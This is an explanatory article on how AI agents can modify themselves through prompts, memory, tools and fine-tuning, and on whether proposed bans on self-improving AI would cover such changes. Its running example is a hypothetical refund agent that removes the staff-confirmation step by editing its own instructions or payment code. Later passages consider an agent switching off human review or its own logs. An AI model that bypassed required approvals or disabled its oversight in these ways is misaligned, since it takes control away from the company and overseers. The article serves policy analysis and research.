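# Can an AI agent get around a ban on self-modification without editing its weights? Prompts, memory, scaffolds and fine-tuning services

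## What counts as an AI agent changing itself?

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing software, answering customers or doing research. Many agents change as a result of their own work. They save notes, rewrite their instructions, add tools, or generate data to train the next version of their model. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and worry about that prospect is one reason some proposals for governing AI would forbid systems to modify themselves. But an agent has several parts, and if a ban covers only one of them, the agent may be able to get the same result by changing another.

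Suppose a food-delivery company runs a customer-service agent and requires a staff member to confirm every refund before the agent pays it. Some weeks later, the agent is paying refunds of a few dollars without asking anyone. It may have rewritten its own instructions, or saved a note that customers respond well to small refunds. It may have changed the payment tool's code to skip the confirmation step. Its model may have been trained further on conversations in which refunds were paid immediately. Or the agent may have edited the model's weights directly.

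This case is invented, but published cases are similar. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with positive feedback, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with memory, includes an agent that turns past small refunds into a universal cost-saving rule.

### The parts of an agent

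The agent is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and there can be anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them. Training sets these numbers. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

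Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It takes minutes to hours, compared with months for the initial training of a large commercial model, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). A company might fine-tune a customer-service bot to keep a consistent tone or learn the vocabulary of its industry.

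A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model in use as a memory-less function that takes in text and returns an answer, keeping nothing from the exchange. To produce an output, it can use only its weights and its context, which is the text it receives for that output. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because other software feeds the earlier turns back in with each new message.

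That other software is part of the scaffold, which many papers call the harness. The scaffold assembles the context, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and keeps the loop running. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write the whole agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which has four components. In the refund agent, the most important of the prompts p is the system prompt, which gives the standing instructions placed before every task, including the one to ask staff first. The memory m holds notes about past cases and the rules for storing and retrieving notes. T consists of the tools, such as the order database and the payment function, and the formats for calling them. The control logic g is the rest of the program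 code, which might route complaints to the right procedure or halt a payment above some limit.

The survey also adds a working state, X, which contains what the agent is using during a task, such as the current conversation, a half-finished plan and the model's cached calculations. X can greatly influence the next action, but Ren and colleagues do not count it as part of the agent proper because the system typically discards it when the task ends.

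They then write the agent's behaviour as π(a | X), the probability of taking action a given the current state, and stress that θ and Σ jointly determine π. This is why the refund agent can arrive at the same conduct by so many roads. If the model becomes more likely to call the payment function straight away, the cause may lie in the numbers or in the text and code around them, and a customer could not tell which. (How far a change of scaffold can really stand in for a change of weights is an empirical matter, and the notation does not settle it.)

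Shao and colleagues divide the agent similarly, into model, memory, tools and workflow. But the boundaries between the parts of Σ are loose. Ren and colleagues point out that a skill, a saved routine that the agent can reuse, may be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or the control code, and can even end up in the weights.

### Lasting changes that the agent brings about

For Ren and colleagues, self-improvement is a lasting update to θ or Σ that the agent's own activity drives. In slightly simplified notation:

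Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E(Aₜ, C))

From the inside out, the formula starts with the current agent Aₜ running on a stream of tasks C. This run, E, produces a signal, which could be a record of what happened, a critique, or a proposed edit. An update rule U then uses the signal to produce the next version of the agent. The formula includes earlier versions because the rule may consult them or return to one. A "lasting" change can therefore be reversed, but it must outlive the task that gave rise to it.

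If a customer persuades the refund agent to skip the confirmation once, only X changes, and the agent treats the next customer as before. If the agent instead saves a note saying that small refunds need no confirmation, m changes, which may affect every later customer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, between local improvement within an episode and adaptation that carries over into later interactions. The same sentence reaches the model as context whether it is in the conversation or the memory file, but it carries over to later conversations only if it is in the memory file.

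The other half of the definition concerns who or what causes the change. If a manager rewrites the system prompt to allow small refunds, p changes, and the agent behaves as if it had rewritten the prompt itself. But the agent did not cause the change, so the change is ordinary maintenance.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can change itself. In the first, the agent's activity produces learning signals, and a separate training process uses them to update the weights, θ, so the agent never edits the weights itself. Σ doesn't change. In the second, the agent changes Σ directly by editing a prompt, reorganising its memory, reconfiguring a tool or altering control code, and θ doesn't change. The second way is usually faster and easier to undo, because an operator can restore an old prompt, whereas a fault trained into the weights is hard to trace.

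A food-delivery agent that can issue refunds is a working example of the first mode. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a system at Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, in which a model serves real customers and its failures supply the training data for its successor. An inspection process looks for failed conversations and separates the model's errors from faults in the procedures or tools. For each model error, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and constructs a verified repair. Training then uses two copies of the model, a teacher that sees the diagnosis and the repair and a student that doesn't, and adjusts the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the trained model was meant to replace.

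In *CARE*, an outside frontier model drives the inspection, diagnosis and repairs, and a person approves each release. Jiang and colleagues call the system self-improving in its weights and training experience, but "not autonomous". They also separate the first mode from the changes that business staff make to procedures, tools and prompts on their own schedule, which are not steps of the loop. The meaning of "self" was already unclear before language models. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called improvement direct when the system is responsible for all the modifications and indirect when people or other systems share the work. By that definition, *CARE* improves indirectly.

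The phrase "modifying itself" most readily brings to mind an agent that opens the file holding its weights and changes the numbers. This route from the refund case fits the survey's general formula, since U can be any update rule, but it has no mode of its own. The survey's two modes, which are meant to capture the principal mechanisms, are changing θ through a learning process and editing Σ directly.

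### Modification need not be improvement

The formula does not require the new agent to be better than the old one, so it also covers changes that make the agent worse. Ren and colleagues bring in performance only later in the survey, when they discuss how to measure progress on tasks that played no part in the update. Self-modification is a lasting change to an agent that the agent itself makes or brings about, whatever its effect. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the agent more capable.

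The distinction is old, but the terms have changed. Yampolskiy described three levels: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He limited the first to programs such as computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection while keeping the same underlying algorithm. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it more broadly, as altering code without necessarily improving performance. The refund agent's behaviour changes, so it fits only the broader definition.

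Whether the refund agent has improved depends on whose measure is used. Customers may rate it higher and staff may have fewer requests to handle, while the company loses money to people who have noticed that it grants refunds easily. Under a ban on self-improvement, someone would therefore have to choose a measure before deciding whether the agent had broken the ban. A ban on self-modification would avoid that choice, but it would also cover many harmless changes. Whether it should cover an agent that merely notes down a fact depends on how self-modification is defined.

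Recursive self-improvement, the third level, requires a system to get better at improving itself. Under the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a change qualifies if the system keeps it and it alters how the system produces its next improvement. The note about small refunds does not qualify. A new routine telling the agent to turn every well-rated conversation into a standing rule would, provided the resulting rules are good. Researchers do not distinguish these levels carefully. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which maps 1,250 recent papers, argues that terms such as "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-evolving" obscure large differences in ambition and risk.

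### A wider idea of what there is to change

The pair (θ, Σ) describes agents as engineers now build them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, start from learning theory and get a broader list. Their self-modifying learner can change along five axes:

- algorithmic: the rule by which it learns;
- representational: the range of input-output patterns it can express at all, which a new retrieval memory can widen;
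- architectural: how information flows between its parts, for instance through a planner or a tool router;
- substrate: the computing machinery and storage it runs on;
- metacognitive: the rule that selects and approves edits.

They study the axes one at a time but expect real agents to change along several at once. An agent that could change along all five could rewrite any aspect of its design, including the procedure for rewriting it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine is an earlier theoretical design for such an agent, and Ren and colleagues count it among the foundations of the field. It changes itself only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected future reward. It can also change both the component that proposes changes and the one that checks the proofs.

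The two schemes disagree about which changes count as self-modification. In classical learning theory, a learner adjusts its parameters inside a fixed family of possible predictors, and Wang and colleagues reserve "self-modification" for changes to what that theory holds fixed. On a strict reading, fine-tuning that leaves the architecture and training rule unchanged is ordinary learning, while adding a retrieval memory is self-modification. A rule that covers only weights does nearly the opposite, since it counts the fine-tuning but not the added memory.

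Their main theorem concerns the family G of all predictors that the agent could reach through edits its own decision rule would accept. Enough data is guaranteed to bring the agent close to the best predictor in G, whatever the data look like, if and only if G has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the predictors in G can label in every possible way. Their toy example is a learner that fits curves and may raise the degree of the curve by one whenever its own measure of success goes up. Without a cap on the degree, the family can grow too large for any amount of data to guarantee a curve close to the best one. So an edit can raise the agent's own measure of success and still undermine its ability to learn, which is another way a modification can fail to be an improvement.

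The theorem assumes independent data from an unchanging source and gives worst-case guarantees, which modern models often outperform, so it doesn't predict how a refund agent will behave. More useful for a ban is Wang and colleagues' argument that the cap must apply to everything the agent can reach by combining edits, because changes to separate parts that are each harmless alone may add up to an unbounded family.

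The metacognitive axis matters for the refund agent too. Suppose a staff member reviews its memory notes every Friday and deletes the bad ones. If the agent found a way to switch off that review, this would be a more consequential change than one to its refund habit. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the review belongs to the update rule U, which is outside the pair (θ, Σ) unless the agent's own control code contains it. A definition that named only the weights and the scaffold could fail to cover that change.

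### The refund agent under a weight-only rule

Call a rule weight-only if it counts a change as self-modification only when the model's weights change. Applied literally to the refund agent, it gives these results:

| How the agent comes to pay without asking | What changes | Self-modification under a weight-only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites its system prompt | p | No |
| It saves a note in memory | m | No |
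| It alters the payment tool's code | T | No |
| A training process fine-tunes its model on its own conversations | θ, through an outside process | Yes on its face, but the wording matters |
| It edits the weights directly | θ | Yes |

The refunds are the same in every row. θ is unchanged in the first three, so the rule does not apply to them, however much the agent's behavior has changed.

Fine-tuning is hard to classify. The weights that now serve customers differ from the earlier ones, which seems to qualify as the agent changing itself. But the agent did not do the training, and a fine-tuning service may leave the original model untouched and deliver a second one. In that case, the agent has started to use a different model, and no existing weights have changed. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on whether "its weights" means a particular file or whatever model the agent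 currently runs on, and on whether a change that the agent requests or causes is one that it makes.

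## What would the proposed bans forbid?

As written, the leading proposals against self-improving AI cover more than changes to weights. Some would forbid an AI system to "improve itself" without saying which part. Others single out a function, such as the controls for shutting a system down. The word "weights" does not appear in the two international texts discussed below, or in a US bill that would only monitor self-improvement. The reported terms of two bills for outright bans don't depend on the word either. But these proposals leave most of their main terms undefined, and several attach their duties to models or training runs, so a court or regulator could still end up with a rule that covers little besides weights.

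### Where the proposals stand

The oldest proposal is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It came out of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. Its red lines are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The statement has no legal force, but its signatories want governments to turn it into national regulation and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of those regulations.

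Later calls often use a narrower phrase. Brakel (2026) urged countries to press AI companies to limit "recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, and credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel's statement, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, was written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. It does not define "recursive self improvement".

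US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and released it on September 23, when it did not yet have a number. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act was at an earlier stage. Khanna gave a summary to CNBC, which reported it on September 28. A day later, Stan (2026) wrote in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that The Next Web, the technology site that published the article, had not seen the bill. This section's account of the wording of Khanna's bill therefore relies on journalists' descriptions of a summary.

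*Article VIII* is part of a draft treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Private authors wrote the treaty, and it binds no state.

Unlike the proposed bans, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would provide for measuring self-improvement without forbidding any of it. PRIA's online legislation tracker lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "Introduced".

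### What has to change

The IDAIS red line prohibits any AI system that can "copy or improve itself" without a human's explicit approval and assistance. The wording covers the AI system as a whole and doesn't mention weights or any other part. An agent's prompts, memory and tools are part of the system in any ordinary sense, since the delivery company could not run its refund service without them. If an agent rewrites its own instructions and does its job better as a result, it has improved itself in the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

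The red line also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it makes no difference whether fine-tuning changes the old weights file or creates a new one.

Another IDAIS red line, on power seeking, may apply to the refund agent. It forbids actions by which an AI system would "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that removes the step at which staff confirm payments has gained some power over the company's money, whichever part it altered to do so. Few people would call that gain undue if it let the agent spend a few dollars, but more would if it let the agent spend millions.

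Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it, contains two bans on self-modification. The first, here called the recursion clause, covers models that recursively self-improve. The second, the controls clause, covers models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

The controls clause lists functions, and a function can be located almost anywhere in a system. A shutdown control is normally program code or a switch in a data centre. Containment consists of network rules, permissions and the boundaries of a test environment. An objective may be in the weights, where training put it, or in a sentence of the system prompt. If a court limited the clause to changes of weights, the items on shutdown and containment would cover almost nothing, though training can make a model more or less likely to comply with a shutdown. That is a good argument for reading the clause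 to cover text and code, but only the bill's definitions could settle it.

Even so, the clause fits the refund agent badly. Containment seems to mean keeping a model off the open internet, since the same bill would set standards for sandboxed test environments, air gaps and kill switches, and add measures to stop models escaping from labs. A broader definition might include the confirmation step, because it limits what the agent can do with money. The instruction to ask staff first is also hardly a core objective. The clause would fit better if the agent rewrote its prompt to put customer ratings above the company's costs.

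Most of the Sanders–Casar bill concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reported two definitions of artificial superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. British campaigners for a similar ban also focus on ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one speaker's warning of a force capable of seizing control of critical infrastructure. The warning does not specify how a system would acquire that ability.

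The Sanders–Casar bill includes self-modification in a list of traits, but accounts of that list differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar had highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

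The sponsors' earlier documents are also inconsistent. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on September 3, includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. The accompanying summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, leaves that ability out of the ban and has a new federal agency supervise its removal. Perhaps the agency would monitor systems for the listed traits and then forbid any that had them, which would reconcile the two accounts. In that case, an agent's mere capacity to modify its functions could make it illegal. If the list is only for monitoring, the same agent could keep running under supervision.

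Altering the payment tool's code or deliberately editing the refund agent's weights modifies one of the agent's "functions" on any reading of the word. It is harder to say whether saving a note does. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. For this trait, the objection is sound if the list is a real ban and "functions" includes the notes and instructions that many ordinary agents keep for themselves. If either condition fails, the objection loses much of its force.

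Article VIII has a different object. It restricts research, and five kinds of it:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, where these would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient;
- distributed training, and training methods suited to widely available hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
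- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An agent that edits its own prompt does none of this, and neither does a company that fine-tunes a customer-service bot by a standard method. The article could apply to an agent that worked out a better way to train frontier models, including its own successors. On a strict reading, a scaffold that makes an existing model far more capable would fall outside the first category, because it is not part of the method for creating that model.

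### Who has to cause it

An agent crosses the IDAIS line on self-improvement as soon as it *can* improve itself unaided, even if it never does. An inspector applying this test to the refund agent would check whether it has permission to write to its prompt file, its memory or its code, and whether it holds the password to a fine-tuning service. The inspector could check all this before anything had gone wrong. However, almost every agent with a memory can write to it, so the test would also cover a great many harmless systems.

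The exception requires both human approval and human assistance. If an agent designs, tests and installs a new set of instructions, and a manager clicks "approve" at the end, the manager has approved the change but hardly assisted with it, so the change is still forbidden on a literal reading. The signatories may have meant only that people must stay involved.

The corresponding words in Khanna's controls clause are "on their own". They fit an agent that rewrites its own code with nobody watching. They fit less well when the agent sends examples to an outside service that trains the model, because another company carried out the change, even though no person decided on it.

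A separate provision in Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. It would not cover a model that switched off its own logs. The controls clause, as reported, would not cover this either, because it lists only objectives, containment and shutdown controls. The bill's summaries may have left logging out of that clause. If the bill itself omits it, an agent could stop recording its own changes without breaking either ban on self-change.

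Under the September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, individuals who attempt to "violate or circumvent" the bill's prohibitions and pauses would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." If a developer whose model was subject to the pause moved all further learning into files that the agent could edit, in order to avoid a training run, prosecutors could call it circumvention. If the agent found that route without anyone's encouragement, it is hard to identify a person or company that attempted to circumvent the pause.

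Article VIII requires states to prevent banned research by "any entity" within their jurisdiction. Whether a scientist or an AI agent does the research should not affect this duty, since a state would have to stop the laboratory either way.

### How large the change has to be

None of the reported provisions sets a minimum size for a change. The IDAIS statement uses the word "improve", so it covers trivial gains but may not cover a dangerous deterioration, and someone has to decide how to measure improvement. The clause on new systems partly avoids this problem because it also covers new systems whose abilities are only similar.

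Khanna's recursion clause and Brakel's statement are narrower because they use the word "recursive". A note about small refunds does not count as recursive, because it does not make the agent any better at improving itself. An agent that rewrote its own procedure for revising its instructions, and revised them better from then on, would count even if none of its weights changed.

People also use the term more loosely, for AI that helps to build later AI. The Monitoring Act, for example, uses "self-improving" only in its short title, and its operative provisions cover AI systems that research or develop an AI system. If Khanna's bill adopted that looser sense, a company that regularly trained its next refund model on the current one's conversations might be running a recursive loop. In the stricter sense, it would not be unless each model also became better at producing its successor.

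A numerical threshold appears in the Sanders–Casar bill, where the temporary pause applies to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. This number barely responds to anything an agent does to itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word-piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on ten million word-pieces would therefore take roughly

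6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is less than a millionth of the threshold. Rewriting a prompt takes no training operations at all. A system comfortably below 10²⁵ would stay below it after either change, whatever the effect on its behaviour.

The definition of superintelligence does not have this weakness, because it depends on what the system can do. The September 3 summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks. A model that reached that level once someone gave it a better scaffold would have qualified, even with its weights unchanged. The definitions that Cappelletti and Stan reported after the bill's release lack this phrase. The sponsors may have dropped it, or the reporters may have shortened the text.

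### Whose approval lifts the ban

Under the IDAIS statement, approval from any human seems to be enough, even without approval from a government or anyone outside the company that profits from the change. Brakel's statement has no approver. The limit would end when the safety research was done, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge that.

The two congressional bans would involve government oversight. Khanna's would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. That agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The pause on advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, according to Stan, a company building or selling advanced AI would need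 a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

Both schemes require approval only before training and before release. The refund agent rewrites its instructions some weeks after it starts work, so an inspector who approved it at release would have approved a combination of weights and scaffold that no longer exists. Auditors inside a frontier lab might notice if one of the lab's own agents did this, but they would not be at the food-delivery company that uses the refund agent.

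Article VIII relies on an international body, which the draft calls the ISIA. The ISIA's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into "Controlled", which may continue under monitoring, and "Banned". It could also redraw the categories as conditions change. If scaffolds turned out to matter as much as training methods, the division could try to add research on them without waiting for a new treaty.

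### How a weight-only reading could come back in

The easiest way around the bans is to exploit their undefined words. The delivery company's lawyer might argue that "the AI" is the model, that the model's file hasn't changed since release, and that a prompt or a memory note is merely a document the AI uses, much as an employee uses a manual. This argument is weak against the IDAIS wording, which refers to systems, but stronger against Khanna's bill, whose reported bans apply to *models*. The bill's controls clause partly counters the argument, since a model's shutdown controls are mostly outside its weights, but the recursion clause contains nothing that counters it.

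Enforcement could also make a broadly worded rule narrower in practice. To support its red lines, IDAIS proposes that governments register "AI models and training runs" above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. When an agent edits its prompt, there is no training run and no new model in the usual sense, so a company would have no obvious reason to report the edit. IDAIS would also put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, through thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Whether that covers self-edited scaffolds depends on what developers test, because results for a model with its original prompt and an empty memory may not hold after the model has accumulated months of its own notes.

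The last way a rule could miss an agent's work on its own prompts and tools is by focusing on successor models, and the Monitoring Act shows how that focus can appear in the explanation of a bill even when the bill's text is broader. The bill would have the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, assess the ability of AI to conduct research on or development of "an artificial intelligence system". A scaffold is part of such a system, so an AI that wrote one would be developing a system in the bill's sense. But the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the same duty as tracking how AI systems develop "subsequent AI models", and Whitesides describes the danger as letting "machines train machines". An official who followed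 that description would count AI's work on the next model but could easily leave out an agent's work on its own prompts and tools.

Under the bill, a frontier developer that signs a testing agreement with the institute would have to disclose, on request, how far AI contributed to building the system under test. This could include any figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work went ahead without human review, and the method behind the estimate. The institute would also have to test whether the system can do AI research by itself. A developer that signs no agreement would owe nothing under these provisions. Because the evaluation takes place before deployment, the bill would produce almost no evidence about changes a deployed agent later makes to itself.

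### The refund agent under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to the five versions of the refund agent. It assumes that no person approved the change, that the change happened once, and that the agent is an ordinary commercial product, well short of superintelligence. The fine-tuning version does not specify who started the training. If company staff did, the agent has not changed itself "on its own" and has had human assistance. Most of the uncertainty in that column comes from this.

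Only two of the seven provisions cover a direct edit to the weights, the clearest case for a weight-only rule. The IDAIS line covers it because engineers would normally call a changed set of weights a new model, and this one has abilities similar to the old one's. They would be less likely to call the same model with a new prompt a new model. The Sanders–Casar trait of modifying its own functions also covers the edit, if Roll Call is right to call the list a ban.

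| Proposal | Rewrites its prompt | Saves a memory note | Alters the payment tool's code | Training process fine-tunes it | Edits its weights directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: no unaided self-improvement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Khanna's recursion clause; Brakel | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Khanna's controls clause | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
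| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar: modifying its own functions, as Roll Call reports it | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| If Anyone Builds It: Article VIII | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Monitoring Act (measures only) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

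## How can an agent rewrite its prompts, memory, tools and scaffold?

An agent can change its own scaffold if it can write to a file that shapes its later behaviour and can work out what to write. Write access is common because programming and office work require creating and editing files. Working out what to write is harder, and most of the research is about that.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into seven steps. A system selects an existing version of the agent to modify, runs it on tasks, analyses the results, writes a change, optionally checks the change for faults, decides whether to accept the new version, and records the outcome. A person, a model or a short program can carry out each step. For a rule about self-modification, the important questions are who writes the change and who accepts it, because the answers largely determine whether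 the agent itself brought about the change.

### Rewriting the prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a method for rewriting prompts automatically, and much later work uses it as a point of comparison. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a system whose prompts may be only a line long. A developer supplies example tasks, a way of scoring the answers, and a feedback function, which returns the score along with any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message. The loop then runs as follows:

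1. It picks one version of the system from a pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs that version on a few example tasks and keeps a full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
3. It gives a language model the current prompt, the record, the scores and the feedback text. The model works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
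4. It runs the revised version on the same few tasks and discards it if the average score has not risen.
5. If the score has risen, it adds the version to the pool and scores it on a second, larger set of tasks, which serves only for choosing between versions.
6. When the budget of runs is used up, it returns the version with the best average on that second set.

One of the test systems searches for documents twice to answer a question. Its original prompt was only an instruction to write a new search query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds an explanation that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, a warning against paraphrasing the question, and examples. In one example, the summary is about a song and the question is about the album, so the model should search for the album.

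The "Pareto" in the name refers to how the loop picks a version in step 1. Building on the version with the best average every time tends to get stuck, so GEPA builds on versions that are the best at something. Suppose three prompts have these (invented) scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

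C has the best average but doesn't lead on any task, so GEPA doesn't build on it. GEPA picks A with probability 2/3, because A leads on two tasks, and B with probability 1/3. A and B may each contain a useful lesson that C has only in part. On four benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always building on the best version so far.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They tested both methods on six benchmarks, starting from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score by 9.62 points and GRPO by 3.68. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts (scored runs on a single task) per benchmark, while GRPO used 24,000. They suggest that GEPA did better because a written record shows why an attempt failed, whereas reinforcement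 learning uses only the score.

Most of GEPA's advantage over GRPO came from two benchmarks that involve searching for documents, where a written tip about how to search probably helps a lot. On AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GRPO did better, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

GEPA doesn't need access to the weights. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model that customers use over the internet, by 12.19 points. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points without any changes.

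The loop raises whatever score the developer gives it. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task or leaving out necessary information. It found one that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to print the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

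Tests on a stronger model have found less benefit. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA with GPT-5.4 on banking and programming tasks, using two different scaffolds. The effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.7. The same agent's score typically varied by two to five points from one pass through the tasks to the next, so these changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, split a small model's prompt into four parts (role, strategy, format and control rules) and used a GEPA-type optimiser to improve each part alone, to find out which one produces the gains. On simulated household tasks, better control rules raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1%, while changes to the other parts made no significant difference. The useful rules were not to repeat an action that had no effect, to open a closed container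 before taking something out of it, and to stop when the goal is met. On a simulated shopping site, the optimiser found no rule worth keeping. Rewriting a prompt seems to help most when an agent keeps making the same mistake and a person or model can describe the fix in words.

In GEPA, a language model writes the edits and an automatic scoring test decides which ones to keep. People choose the tasks, the score, the feedback, the selection rule and the budget, and the weights stay fixed. A developer normally starts the process, so it is doubtful that this counts as an agent changing itself. But GEPA's code is public, so an agent that can run programs could in principle apply it to its own prompt file.

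### Turning experience into notes and skills

An agent can update its memory without searching through competing versions. During or after a task, the scaffold prompts the model to pick out anything worth keeping and saves the answer as text. For each new task, the scaffold adds some or all of these notes to the context. It can load a short file in full every time. If there are too many notes for that, it usually searches them by meaning. An embedding model turns each note into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold then fetches the notes whose lists are closest to that of the new request.

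The model then receives the note as text, alongside the developer's instructions. "Small refunds need no confirmation" is phrased as a fact, but a model that reads it just before handling a refund may well follow it as a rule. Some scaffolds put the memory file into the system prompt, so the note appears among the standing instructions. A developer can label the notes as background information, but the label is also text, and its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

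A skill is usually longer than a note and may include programs the agent can run. The agent typically sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file when a task requires it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, developed a method, ACE, for letting such notes build up into what they call a playbook. The same model does three jobs:

- As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which existing notes were useful or misleading.
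- As the Reflector, it examines the attempt and draws lessons from it.
- As the Curator, it turns the lessons into a few short entries.

Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook without using a language model. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful. A clean-up step compares embeddings and removes redundant entries.

ACE adds entries one at a time because letting a model rewrite all its notes can destroy them. In a test of an earlier method that did this, at step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens (word-pieces) long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

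The main test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had the correct answers during practice, while GEPA reached 46.4 with correct answers. ACE reached 57.2 when the Reflector had only the results of running the agent's code. ACE took 357 rollouts and under three hours, compared with 1,434 rollouts and about fifteen hours for GEPA.

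Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE in a setting closer to how an agent works in practice, where it attempted each test task before updating its notes. It scored 56.1 without earlier practice and 59.5 after practising on other tasks.

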